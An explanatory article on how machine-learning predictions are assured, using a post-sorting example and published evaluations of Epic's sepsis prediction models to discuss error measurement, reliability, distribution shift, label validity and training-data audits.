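# Assuring the accuracy and reliability of machine-learning predictions, and the role of training data

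## What it means to assure a machine-learning prediction

Machine learning produces computer programs from examples. A programmer collects cases with known answers and runs an algorithm that searches for a rule that reproduces those answers, rather than writing the rule by hand. The resulting function, called a *model* or *predictor*, maps an input to a predicted output, such as a scanned page to the word "invoice" or a patient's record to a risk of readmission. Assuring a model means using evidence and argument to justify confidence that it is accurate and reliable enough for a stated use. For ordinary software, some of that confidence comes from comparing the program with a written description of what it should do. Machine-learning models usually have no such description, which causes most of the difficulty in assuring them.

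### Fitting a rule to examples

For example, an office might want software to separate the letters in its incoming post from the invoices. A clerk goes through 10,000 old scans and marks each one "letter" or "invoice". This answer is the scan's *label*, and some labels will be wrong because clerks get tired and some pages are unusual. The computer stores each scan as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each dot. The model is a formula with many adjustable settings, called *parameters*, that turns the grid into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counts as "invoice".

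Training starts from arbitrary parameter values. The algorithm computes scores for a batch of pages, measures how far they are from the labels, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the gap. It repeats these steps batch after batch, many thousands of times, without anyone defining what an invoice is.

In *Machine Learning in Production*, Kästner (2025) compares two functions to show that machine learning lacks a full specification to test against. The documentation of a function that computes tax deductions can cite the relevant part of the tax code, and a second programmer can test the function against it. The documentation of a function that transcribes speech can only give the purpose, which is to return the text spoken in the recording. It does not specify which output is right for a mumbled word, or how many errors are acceptable. Kästner argues that people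 turn to machine learning precisely where they cannot specify the function they want, so they settle for "good enough on average" instead of "correct". In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, Shaw (2026) describes the outputs of generative AI as "probably approximately correct", a phrase from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, and any assurance about them as a statement of probability.

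Ordinary software rarely has a complete formal specification either, as Kästner concedes, and engineers have long built safe systems out of unreliable parts. Shaw adds that engineers mostly stop once a result is good enough for the job. But machine learning does change where the requirements are found. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of assurance methods, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021) observe that the data "encode the requirements" for the model. If the clerk's 10,000 pages include no handwritten invoices, the office has unknowingly left them out of its requirements.

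### Measured error and true error

Before training, the office divides its pages into three sets. The algorithm uses the *training set*, about 8,000 pages, to fit the parameters. The developers use the *validation set*, another 1,000, to choose between versions of the model, such as a larger and a smaller one. The *test set*, the last 1,000, serves only to measure the chosen version. The term "validation" can be confusing because, as Ashmore and colleagues point out, software engineers use it to mean an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs, which is nearly the opposite of a developer's routine check during training.

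The division exists because a model with enough parameters can do well on its training pages by fitting accidents, such as a coffee stain that happened to fall on three invoices. This is *overfitting*. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a survey of the philosophical literature by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, gives an extreme case in which a deep neural network trained on pure noise fits the noise closely, then fails on anything new. Choosing the best of fifty versions has a milder form of the same effect, since part of the winner's score is due to luck. Their strict rule is therefore that developers may use a test set only once. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) agrees that, in theory, reusing test data on its face invalidates the statistical guarantee. Each page added to the test set makes the measurement more precise but leaves one fewer page for training.

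The *true error rate* of a model *f* is the probability that it is wrong on a new case from a stated population:

true error = P( *f*(X) ≠ Y ),

where X is a page and Y its right answer. Nobody can observe this number, because the population includes pages that have yet to arrive. The *measured error rate* is the share of test pages on which the model's output differs from the label. If the model gets 50 of the 1,000 wrong, its measured error is 5% and its *accuracy* on that set is 95%. Both rates belong to one finished model. Researchers often want something else, the average performance of a learning algorithm over the many training sets it might have received, and *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) keeps the two quantities apart. An office about to install one particular model needs the figure for that model, and needs a new figure if it retrains.

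What connects the measured rate to the true one is the assumption that the cases are *i.i.d.*, independent and identically distributed: each test page is a separate random draw, and every draw comes from the same population as the pages the model will later receive. Ten pages of one long invoice are not independent draws. Test pages from the Leeds branch are not draws from the post in Cardiff. Where the assumption holds, and nobody used the test pages to pick the model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading test:

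P( |measured error − true error| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2*n*ε²),

with *n* the number of test pages. For 1,000 pages and a gap of 5 percentage points, the right-hand side is about 0.013. A test of that size will therefore miss the true rate by more than 5 points at most about once in 75 tries.

### Accuracy and reliability

Suppose two models each label 950 of the 1,000 test pages correctly. Model A's 50 errors are the 50 handwritten invoices in the set, all of which it labels as letters. Model B's errors are spread across every type of page, with no pattern anyone can find. The office can use Model A if a clerk takes out the handwritten pages, because the model labels the rest correctly. With Model B, the office can catch the errors only by checking every page by hand, which is the work the software was meant to save.

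B is better in some respects, though. A plumber who writes invoices by hand never gets paid under A. And if handwritten invoices grew from 5% of the post to 20%, A's accuracy would drop to 80%, while B's would barely change.

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions on a stated set of cases, so it cannot distinguish A from B. *Reliability* is how dependably performance holds across repeated runs, groups, places and times, including whether the model signals when it is likely to be wrong. The word has no standard definition; *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) notes that its meaning varies between industries. In engineering, it means the ability to deliver required performance over a defined period under specified conditions. By that definition, according to Pan, Hong and Xie's *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a reliability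 claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. An average score on a benchmark (a standard public test) does not define failure or describe the operating conditions.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure the difference between accuracy and reliability for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks in several steps with software tools. They divide reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limited harm when something goes wrong. Their consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. The formula alone shows that agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. With 50% accuracy, an agent that always solves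 the same half of its tasks scores 1, while one that solves every task half the time scores 0. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose considerably and overall reliability only slightly. The size of that gap is uncertain, because the result rests on two benchmarks, one with just 26 usable tasks, and on one of several possible ways of combining the scores.

In the philosophy of science, Grote and colleagues begin by defining reliability as accuracy on cases from the training population, then argue that this is too narrow, because populations change and because people, not models, usually make the final decision. They discuss *computational reliabilism*, which adapts an older theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this account, a user may trust a model with a history of correct outputs, without knowing how it works inside, if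 certain safeguards are in place: formal checks and benchmark tests, trials under varied conditions, a record of use, and the trust of relevant experts. Grote and colleagues doubt that a record of use and expert trust can justify much confidence in courts or clinics, where the arrival of models is itself disrupting the standards that experts would apply. They also report an argument by the philosopher Vandenburgh that a guarantee of accuracy does not amount to knowledge, because knowledge requires that a model respond to the right features and that it would still have been right if circumstances had been somewhat different.

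### When the post changes

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the population that supplied the training or test data and the population the model is used on. There are three kinds.

- *Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs alone. The office buys a new scanner and every page comes out greyer, but an invoice is still an invoice.
- *Label shift* is a change in how common each answer is. At the end of the financial year invoices go from 40% of the post to 70%, and each one looks as invoices always have.
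- *Concept shift* is a change in which answer is right for a given input. The accounts department announces that payment reminders, which clerks used to file as letters, now count as invoices. The same page, dot for dot, has a new right answer.

Software can detect greyer scans from the images alone, but a pure concept shift doesn't show in the images, so someone has to label new pages to discover it. Grote and colleagues mention a medical case of concept shift in which the virus behind COVID-19 mutated and many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value.

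Ashmore and colleagues list ways that the data a model receives in use can differ from its test data. The original data may have been too narrow, or the owner may have extended the system to new uses. Equipment that feeds the model may break, as when a camera lens cracks. An adversary may tamper with the inputs. The process that produces the data may also change, which they consider especially troublesome when people are reacting to the model. For example, once advertisers notice that pages headed "INVOICE" go to the accounts desk, they have a reason to print that heading on their leaflets. After any of these changes, the guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality still covers the old post but not the post the office now receives.

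### Claim, evidence and argument

An assurance consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting them. The claim might be that the model is wrong on no more than 7% of typed single-page scans from the office's present scanner. The evidence is the test, with 50 errors in 1,000 pages. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim: the test pages are a random sample of recent post, the labels are sound, no developer used those pages to choose the model, and the post has not changed since. Any of these statements could be false without changing the measured 5% error rate. In safety-critical industries, engineers set out all three parts in a structured document called an assurance case. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes one template for such arguments, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous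 Systems), and applies it to a neural network, with separate arguments about the data, the design and training, and the tests. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence stays valid only while the conditions behind it remain materially the same.

Statistics supports claims about a population much more readily than claims about the next page. This is partly because the guarantee covers the procedure of drawing a test set and, as Grote and colleagues stress, applies only before the draw. Once the 1,000 pages are drawn, we can't tell from the inequality whether they are representative.

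The other reason is that an error rate is an average. Model A gets every handwritten invoice wrong and every other page right, so even if its true error rate is 5%, no single page has a 5% chance of error. The office could make separate claims about narrower groups, such as handwritten invoices or handwritten invoices in blue ink, and test each on its own pages. But each narrower claim leaves fewer pages to test it on, and a claim about one particular page leaves none. A model can also attach a confidence to each prediction. Checking those confidences against how often the model is right (*calibration*) narrows the gap between the average and the individual page, but this check is also an average over groups of cases.

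### Where evidence can come from

Ashmore and colleagues divide a model's life cycle into four stages and list the properties that someone making an assurance argument would want to show at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Properties to show |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | People collect, label, supplement and analyse the examples | Relevant to the intended use; complete in its coverage; balanced between classes and features; accurate in measurements and labels |
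| Model learning | Developers choose a type of model, fit it and compare versions | Performs well; robust to unfamiliar inputs; reusable; open to interpretation |
| Model verification | Testers, preferably independent ones, try the model on separate data or prove properties of it | Comprehensive; relevant to the real context; comprehensible to those who must act on the results |
| Model deployment | Engineers build the model into a larger system, monitor it and update it | Fit for purpose in that system; tolerable when wrong; adaptable |

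The stages form a loop. If the model fails on handwritten invoices during verification, the developers go back and collect more of them or change the model. Data gathered while the model is in use can start another round.

"Tolerable", the least obvious entry, means that the model will sometimes be wrong but the surrounding system can handle the error. Kästner's chapter *From Models to Systems* describes a toaster that uses machine learning to set the toasting time. It may occasionally burn the toast, but a hard limit on that time, a temperature sensor or a thermal fuse will keep it from starting a fire. Each of these safeguards supports a claim about safety without making the model more accurate.

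The survey dates from 2021 and assumes a component with one task and its own data set. General-purpose language models fit this scheme less well. Grote and colleagues ask whether anyone can still test a model on unseen data when its training data included most of the internet.

### The belief about good data

Many people who build or buy machine-learning systems believe that good data make good predictions. They have a solid reason to believe this, because if the data serve as the specification, a fault in the data is a fault in the requirements. Neglecting data can cause serious failures even in conventional software. Shaw recalls that in July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The company had validated its code months earlier, and the faulty release contained only data.

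As it stands, the belief is too vague to test. As a first definition, "good" could mean relevant, complete, balanced and accurate in the survey's sense. The rest of the sentence combines two claims. The first is that good data cause a model fitted to them to predict well in its intended use. The second is that knowing the data are good justifies relying on the predictions without much further evidence. A buyer who wants to skip the later stages needs the second claim, which is much stronger. It would fail if two models, fitted to the same good data and equally accurate on the same test set, behaved differently on the pages that arrive next month.

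## Stating which predictions must be right, and how often

The office's claim of an error rate of at most 7% on typed single-page scans counts an invoice filed as a letter and a letter filed as an invoice as equally bad. That may be acceptable for post, but not for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat sepsis more successfully when they start early, and a missed case can be fatal. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, but enough false alarms will lead staff to ignore the true ones. Sepsis is also uncommon. If 3.3% of patients develop it, a program that never raises an alarm is 96.7% accurate even though it misses every case.

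### Four measures and the base rate

A sepsis model gives each patient a score, and the hospital picks a *threshold* at which the score sets off an alarm. Four measures describe the result better than accuracy does.

- *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition who set off the alarm.
- *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition who do not.
- *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true.
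- *Area under the curve* (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10,000 patients pass through a hospital where 3.3% develop sepsis. Of the 330 with sepsis, 264 set off the alarm. Of the 9,670 without it, 967 do too. So 264 of 1,231 alarms are true, about 21%. On a ward where 20% of patients develop sepsis, the same model would raise 2,400 alarms per 10,000 patients and 1,600 would be true, about 67%. With *p* for the share of patients who have the condition (the *base rate*),

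PPV = sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

In the first hospital, the model's predictions are correct for 89.7% of patients. The model is less accurate than the program that never raises an alarm, but much more useful.

AUC does not depend on the base rate, but it does not specify which threshold to use. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested a score for predicting opioid addiction and overdose from Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of US hospitals. The score's AUC was 0.815, which is considered excellent, but only 185 of the 2,362 patients who later became addicted or overdosed had a high score.

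### A claim that can fail

A testable claim about a sepsis model might read as follows. Among adults seen at a named hospital, at least 60% of those who meet the Sepsis-3 criteria during their stay will have scored 25 or more before any clinician orders treatment. At least one in five patients who reach that score will go on to meet the criteria. A test must support both figures with 95% confidence.

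The claim specifies the outcome and its definition (Sepsis-3, a published set of criteria), the unit (one patient's stay), the population and site, the metrics (sensitivity and PPV) and the threshold. It also specifies that the hospital will tolerate missing 40% of cases and four in five alarms being false. The required confidence determines how many patients the test needs.

Developers sometimes work this way. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a model intended to find 80% of sepsis patients within an hour of their arrival in the emergency department, with at most 15 false alarms a day. On 93,733 later visits, the model reached 76.4% sensitivity, narrowly missing the first target. Its false-positive rate of 4.7%, or roughly 10 false alarms a day, met the second. The developers called this performance adequate, but because they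 stated their targets, readers who disagree can see how far it fell short.

### The Epic Sepsis Model, version 1

Epic released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Several times an hour, the model uses each patient's electronic record to compute a score from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, which had supplied none of the training data. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model raised alarms in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

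About 12% of the patients with an alarm had sepsis, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alarm would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case. If they responded to every alarm and looked for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have to evaluate 109, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic objected that the Michigan team had set the alarm threshold low, but Epic itself recommended a threshold between five and eight.

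The two sides had also predicted different things. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, explains that Epic had identified sepsis cases from hospital bills and dated their onset to the moment a clinician intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but considered the definition it used imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

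A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found that version 1's measured accuracy depended heavily on when its predictions were made. Across the same 77,582 hospitalizations, the AUC was 0.87 using every score up to discharge and 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria. It was 0.47, no better than guessing, using only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria, and the model used antibiotics as an input, so much of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from doctors who already suspected it.

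Some of that fall happens just because a patient's record holds less information earlier in the stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used no data on clinicians' orders. Its score also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than the Epic model's.

### Version 2, and why its scores disagree

Version 2, released in 2022, uses a different type of model, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 encounters in four US health systems and found that it performed better than version 1 at every site and on every measure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalizations in the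 Tufts hospitals around Boston. About 3.3% of cases in each study involved sepsis.

| Study | What counts as one prediction | AUC | True alarms (PPV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | One result per stay | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Every score, for sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75–0.85 | 3–5% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Every score, for sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75–0.86 | 2–4% |
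| Tuttle and colleagues | One result per stay | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | One result per hour, for sepsis within 8 hours | 0.62 | 4% |

The two Tufts rows describe the same model, the same patients and the same definition of sepsis. To get one result per stay, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This makes the model look better in two ways. It ignores any false alarm raised more than eight hours before onset. It also gives the model little time to raise false alarms for patients without sepsis, who went home after a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it. Scoring hour by hour removes both advantages, and the model then raises 24 false alarms for each true one.

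Hospitals often mute repeat alarms to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alarm, the AUC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms mute later ones that matter. Wong and colleagues (2026) still recommend muting to reduce the number of alarms, but note that it can't make the remaining ones more accurate.

It is less clear why the hourly figure at Tufts is so far below the 0.75 to 0.85 in the four systems. Unlike Tufts, those systems had tuned the model. The averaging probably matters as well, because the Tufts team computed a separate AUC for each hour of the stay, which compares patients only with others at the same stage. If all the scores are pooled, a model also gets credit for the fact that most sepsis begins early.

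The model's performance also depends on the hospital. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a very different share of its cases. The large referral hospitals had the lowest AUCs. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar pattern for version 1, which did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

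### Which sepsis?

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one model on the same patients under three definitions of sepsis. They ran version 2, trained locally on Sepsis-3, on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the northeastern US. The AUC was 0.94 for SEP-1, the definition used for US hospital quality reports. It was 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for the Adult Sepsis Event, which public-health agencies use to track the disease. But Sepsis-3 had the highest PPV, with about 11% of alarms true, against 7% for SEP-1 and 6% for the Adult Sepsis Event. One reason is that Sepsis-3 had a higher base rate than SEP-1, since 2.9% of encounters met it compared with 1.2%.

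AUC depends on which patients without the condition are included, though not on the base rate itself. About two thirds of these encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and a patient with a sprained ankle is easy to rank below one with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 drops from 0.89 to 0.75.

A pooled average over such studies is therefore hard to interpret. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) put the sepsis model's AUC at 0.65. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies concerned first-generation models. That objection is fair for the sepsis model, because version 2 clearly beat version 1 on the same patients.

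### What a clinician needs to know

A clinician who hears an alarm wants to know how likely the patient is to develop sepsis soon, and whether the alarm adds anything to what staff have already noticed. An AUC does not give that likelihood. The PPV per alarm comes closest, and over four hours it was 2% to 4% in the four systems. But a four-hour window counts earlier warnings as false, and at Oregon Health & Science University the median true alarm came 10.3 hours before onset. If an alarm only puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the stay is a reasonable window, and staff then check four to eight alarms for each case of sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues acknowledge that hour-by-hour scoring depends on such choices and is not conclusive.

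The version 2 alarm adds much more to what staff already know than version 1 did. When Wong and colleagues (2026) measured version 2 against the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no loss in AUC under Sepsis-3 when they kept only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics, but a drop to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test. Neither study measured whether the alarms save lives, which also depends on how staff respond to them.

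### The label and the illness

All of these figures measure agreement with a label. *Construct validity* is how well the label, and the model's prediction of it, represent what people care about. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that a record can be correct and still measure something other than what it is used to measure. Arrest records reflect where the police look as well as who offends, so a model that predicts arrests more accurately may be no better at predicting offending.

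Sepsis labels have this fault. For the 2026 validation, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated was recorded as not having it, and any alarm the model raised for that patient counted as false. The label is therefore least reliable for the patients who would benefit most from a warning. It can also make the model look more accurate than it is, because an alarm may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then make the patient count as a case. The team acknowledges this, and found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect less likely. The problem did not arise at Tufts and Mass General Brigham, where clinicians never saw the scores.

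Better data of the same kind won't help. Even if a hospital had complete, error-free records of every bill for sepsis, a model fitted to them would still predict billing. Mukundan and colleagues argue more generally that if two explanations fit every recorded observation equally well, no number of further observations of that kind can decide between them. A different kind of data can, such as the labels in *Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection*, which came from a specialist team that reviewed suspected cases within hours instead of relying on codes entered at discharge. But a patient reached the team only by one of six routes, such as a doctor's suspicion or an automatic alert, so the labels omit anyone all six missed.

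### Claims too narrow to use

When the evidence does not support a claim, Mukundan and colleagues advise an institution to narrow it. But a developer can keep narrowing a claim until it is true but useless. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports that when Epic's separate model for children raised no alarm, the child was free of sepsis 99% of the time. Only 189 of the 166,943 visits in that study involved sepsis, so a doctor who ignored the model and assumed that no child had sepsis would also be right more than 99% of the time.

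Excluding patients from a study can have a similar effect. Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour of a visit until a blood count is available, so the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining cases means detecting about 42% of all cases.

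The hospital can still use that restriction if it states how many cases it excludes, because staff can see that a patient has no blood count yet and can watch that patient by other means. Similarly, the office can limit its claim to typed pages because a clerk can see that a page is handwritten. But nobody at the bedside can see that sepsis will begin within eight hours, and the Tufts figure of 0.86 depends on choosing scores with that knowledge.

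## Checking the training data

The office has 10,000 labelled pages for building a model that meets its claim about typed single-page scans. Before training the model, it can check where the pages came from, which conditions they cover, whether the labels are right, whether any pages are repeated, whether anything in them reveals the answer, and what documentation exists.

### Provenance and coverage

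A provenance check establishes who collected each record, where and when, and how people or software have processed it since. An office might discover that every scan came from its Leeds branch, or that the clerk who labelled the scans was following last year's instructions. A hospital might discover that its sepsis labels came from billing records. The records seldom contain this information. The check takes little work if someone wrote the facts down during collection, but reconstructing them later may be impossible, as with text gathered from millions of websites.

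A coverage check compares the data with the conditions in which the model will work. *Sufficiency of training data*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, gives the example of a set of German road signs, which is not relevant to a car that will drive in Britain. A set of animal photographs can also fail the check if each kind of animal always appears against the same background, because it lacks the combinations needed to distinguish the animal from the scenery.

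To check coverage, the office lists the conditions that matter, such as branch, scanner and page layout, and counts the pages in each combination. Counting is quick, but someone has to record the conditions for every page. Each yes-or-no condition also doubles the number of combinations, so ten conditions make 1,024, which leaves about eight training pages per combination even if the pages are evenly spread. The count can only reveal gaps in the conditions the office listed.

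### How wrong labels do harm

Suppose 400 of the 8,000 training pages, or 5%, have the wrong label. If the clerk made these errors at random, about 95% of the labels on any common kind of page are still right. A model that gives each kind of page its most common label will therefore label those pages correctly. Even a clerk who mislabels 20% of pages at random does little harm to predictions for common kinds. At that rate, the chance that most of a kind's labels are wrong is about 6% with five pages and about 1 in 2,700 with 25 pages.

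Now suppose the 400 wrong labels came from the clerk marking all 400 handwritten invoices "letter". The model learns to classify handwritten invoices as letters, so it will get 5% of the post wrong. Ten times as many pages labelled by the same clerk would only reinforce the mistake. If the clerk also labelled the test pages, the test won't reveal the problem, because this model would score 0% error while the harmless one above would score about 5%.

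Random errors average out only if the model does not overfit to them. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced about 60% of the labels at random in several sets of photographs. In the set with ten classes, the right label still outnumbered each wrong one by about six to one, yet the networks eventually fit almost all of the wrong labels. Retraining without the examples that the researchers' audit flagged raised accuracy on clean test photographs by 28 to 47 percentage points.

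### Auditing the labels

One way to audit labels is to have two clerks label the same pages independently. Their raw agreement is too flattering, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of pages on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose that, of 200 pages, both clerks call 70 invoices and 110 letters, and they split evenly on the other 20. They agree on 90%. Each uses "invoice" 40% of the time, so *p*ₑ = 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 and κ = 0.38/0.48, or about 0.79. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.

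The correction matters most for rare labels. If two doctors each find sepsis in 30 of 1,000 records, but only 10 records are on both lists, they agree on 96% of the records but have a kappa of 0.31. *Fleiss's kappa* extends the idea to three or more annotators, using the share of annotator pairs who agree on each item. Both versions require at least one extra label per item checked. A low kappa suggests careless work or unclear instructions, but labels with a high kappa may still be wrong, because two annotators who learned the same wrong rule can agree perfectly.

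An expert who relabels a random sample can estimate the actual error rate. For a rate near *p* and a margin of *e*, at 95% confidence, the sample needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

labels. To estimate a 10% error rate to within one point takes about 3,460. At 30 seconds a page that is 29 hours of an expert's time. The number is nearly the same for a million pages as for a billion, though the office, with only 10,000, could manage with about 2,570. A margin of two points would need a quarter as many labels from a large set. Sampling can catch consistent errors if the expert works from the right definition, but it leaves the wrong labels outside the sample where they are.

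*Confident learning* looks for the individual errors by comparing each label with a model's predictions. Eight pages are enough to show how it works.

| Page | Recorded label | Probability of invoice | Probability of letter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice | 0.95 | 0.05 | Agrees |
| 2 | Invoice | 0.90 | 0.10 | Agrees |
| 3 | Invoice | 0.85 | 0.15 | Agrees |
| 4 | Invoice | 0.10 | 0.90 | Probably a letter |
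| 5 | Letter | 0.20 | 0.80 | Agrees |
| 6 | Letter | 0.30 | 0.70 | Agrees |
| 7 | Letter | 0.55 | 0.45 | Undecided |
| 8 | Letter | 0.95 | 0.05 | Probably an invoice |

1. Split the data into, say, four parts. Train a model on three and predict the fourth, then rotate, so that no page's own label influences its probabilities.
2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the pages recorded under it. For invoices this is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.10)/4 = 0.70. For letters it is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.05)/4 = 0.50.
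3. Assign each page to the class whose threshold it reaches, or to the more probable one if it reaches both. Page 7 reaches neither. The model leans slightly towards "invoice", but less than it does for a typical invoice, so the method leaves the page alone.
4. Flag the pages whose assigned class differs from the recorded label, here pages 4 and 8.
5. Estimate the error rate. One of the four "invoice" labels looks wrong, as does one of the three "letter" labels that the method could decide. Scaling the second figure up to four pages gives 1 + 1.33 suspected errors in eight, or 29%.

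The main drawback is the extra training runs, which are necessary because a model that has fitted a wrong label will predict it confidently. Li and colleagues' method, the *label-swap audit*, avoids these runs by working on the finished model. It calculates which parameters each example would change most if training continued, and compares that pattern with the average pattern for each class. The audit flags an example if its pattern fits better after its label is swapped for the closest alternative.

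The audit was tested on photographs labelled by people, with about 40% of the labels wrong, after the model had fitted nearly all of the errors. With ten classes, the audit found 72% of the wrong labels (its *recall*), and 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong (its *precision*). With 100 classes, recall was 45% and precision was 96%. A second type of network gave similar precision, but its recall was only 61% with ten classes and 31% with 100. Checking 5,000 images took 14 to 27 seconds, while confident learning took about 23 minutes of computing.

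Confident learning still estimated the error rate more accurately, finding on average 93% of the true rate, compared with 74% for the label-swap audit, although a smaller share of the examples it flagged were mislabeled. The label-swap audit also did much worse on text. In three language tasks where about 40% of labels were wrong, it mostly flagged between 1% and 12% of the examples once the models had fitted the errors.

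Li and colleagues also tested consistent errors by changing 40% of the labels in some classes to one similar class, such as from truck to car. The precision of confident learning fell to 0.77 with ten classes and 0.56 with 100, while that of the label-swap audit stayed at about 0.95. But most trucks still had the right label. If every truck were labeled as a car, neither method could find the error, because nothing in the data would show that the labels were wrong.

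Labels for language models are often ratings of whole answers, which makes errors harder to define. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for top-rated answers that made a model worse at predicting other top-rated answers to similar questions. They paired these answers with similar ones that had received low ratings, and asked a language model whether both had the same flaw, which would make the ratings contradictory. It confirmed a contradiction in 18 of 70 pairs, compared with 4 of 70 randomly chosen pairs. On a larger set of 160,800 human preferences, scoring every record took 9.7 hours on one high-end processor, and repairing or removing the flagged records improved the retrained model's overall accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.6 points.

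### Duplicates, giveaways and documentation

A computer can find exact duplicates among millions of records in minutes. Finding near-duplicates, such as two scans of the same page, takes more computing and requires a decision about how similar two records must be to count as duplicates. Duplicates give some cases too much weight in training. If one copy of a page is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model can also score well by memorizing the page.

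*Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), from the standards body ETSI, reports 24 pairs of identical records in a well-known set of 32,561 records from the 1994 US census. Researchers use the set to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. It has no personal identifiers, so some pairs may be different people who gave the same answers. Song and colleagues point out that removing duplicates does not fix contradictory labels on similar records.

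A feature causes *leakage* if it contains information about the answer that nobody would have at the moment of prediction. If accounts staff stamp invoices "PAID" before scanning them for the archive, a model trained on the archive can learn to rely on the stamp, which is missing from incoming post. The first Epic sepsis model, which used antibiotics as an input, is a milder case. A feature can also be a *shortcut*, which predicts the label in the collected data but has no dependable link to the task, such as the scenery behind the animals.

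Developers look for both problems by testing how well each feature predicts the label by itself, and by asking when and why somebody recorded it. The test takes very little computing, but answering the questions requires someone who knows how the office or hospital works. Images have no separate columns to test, so shortcuts in them often go unnoticed until somebody tests the model.

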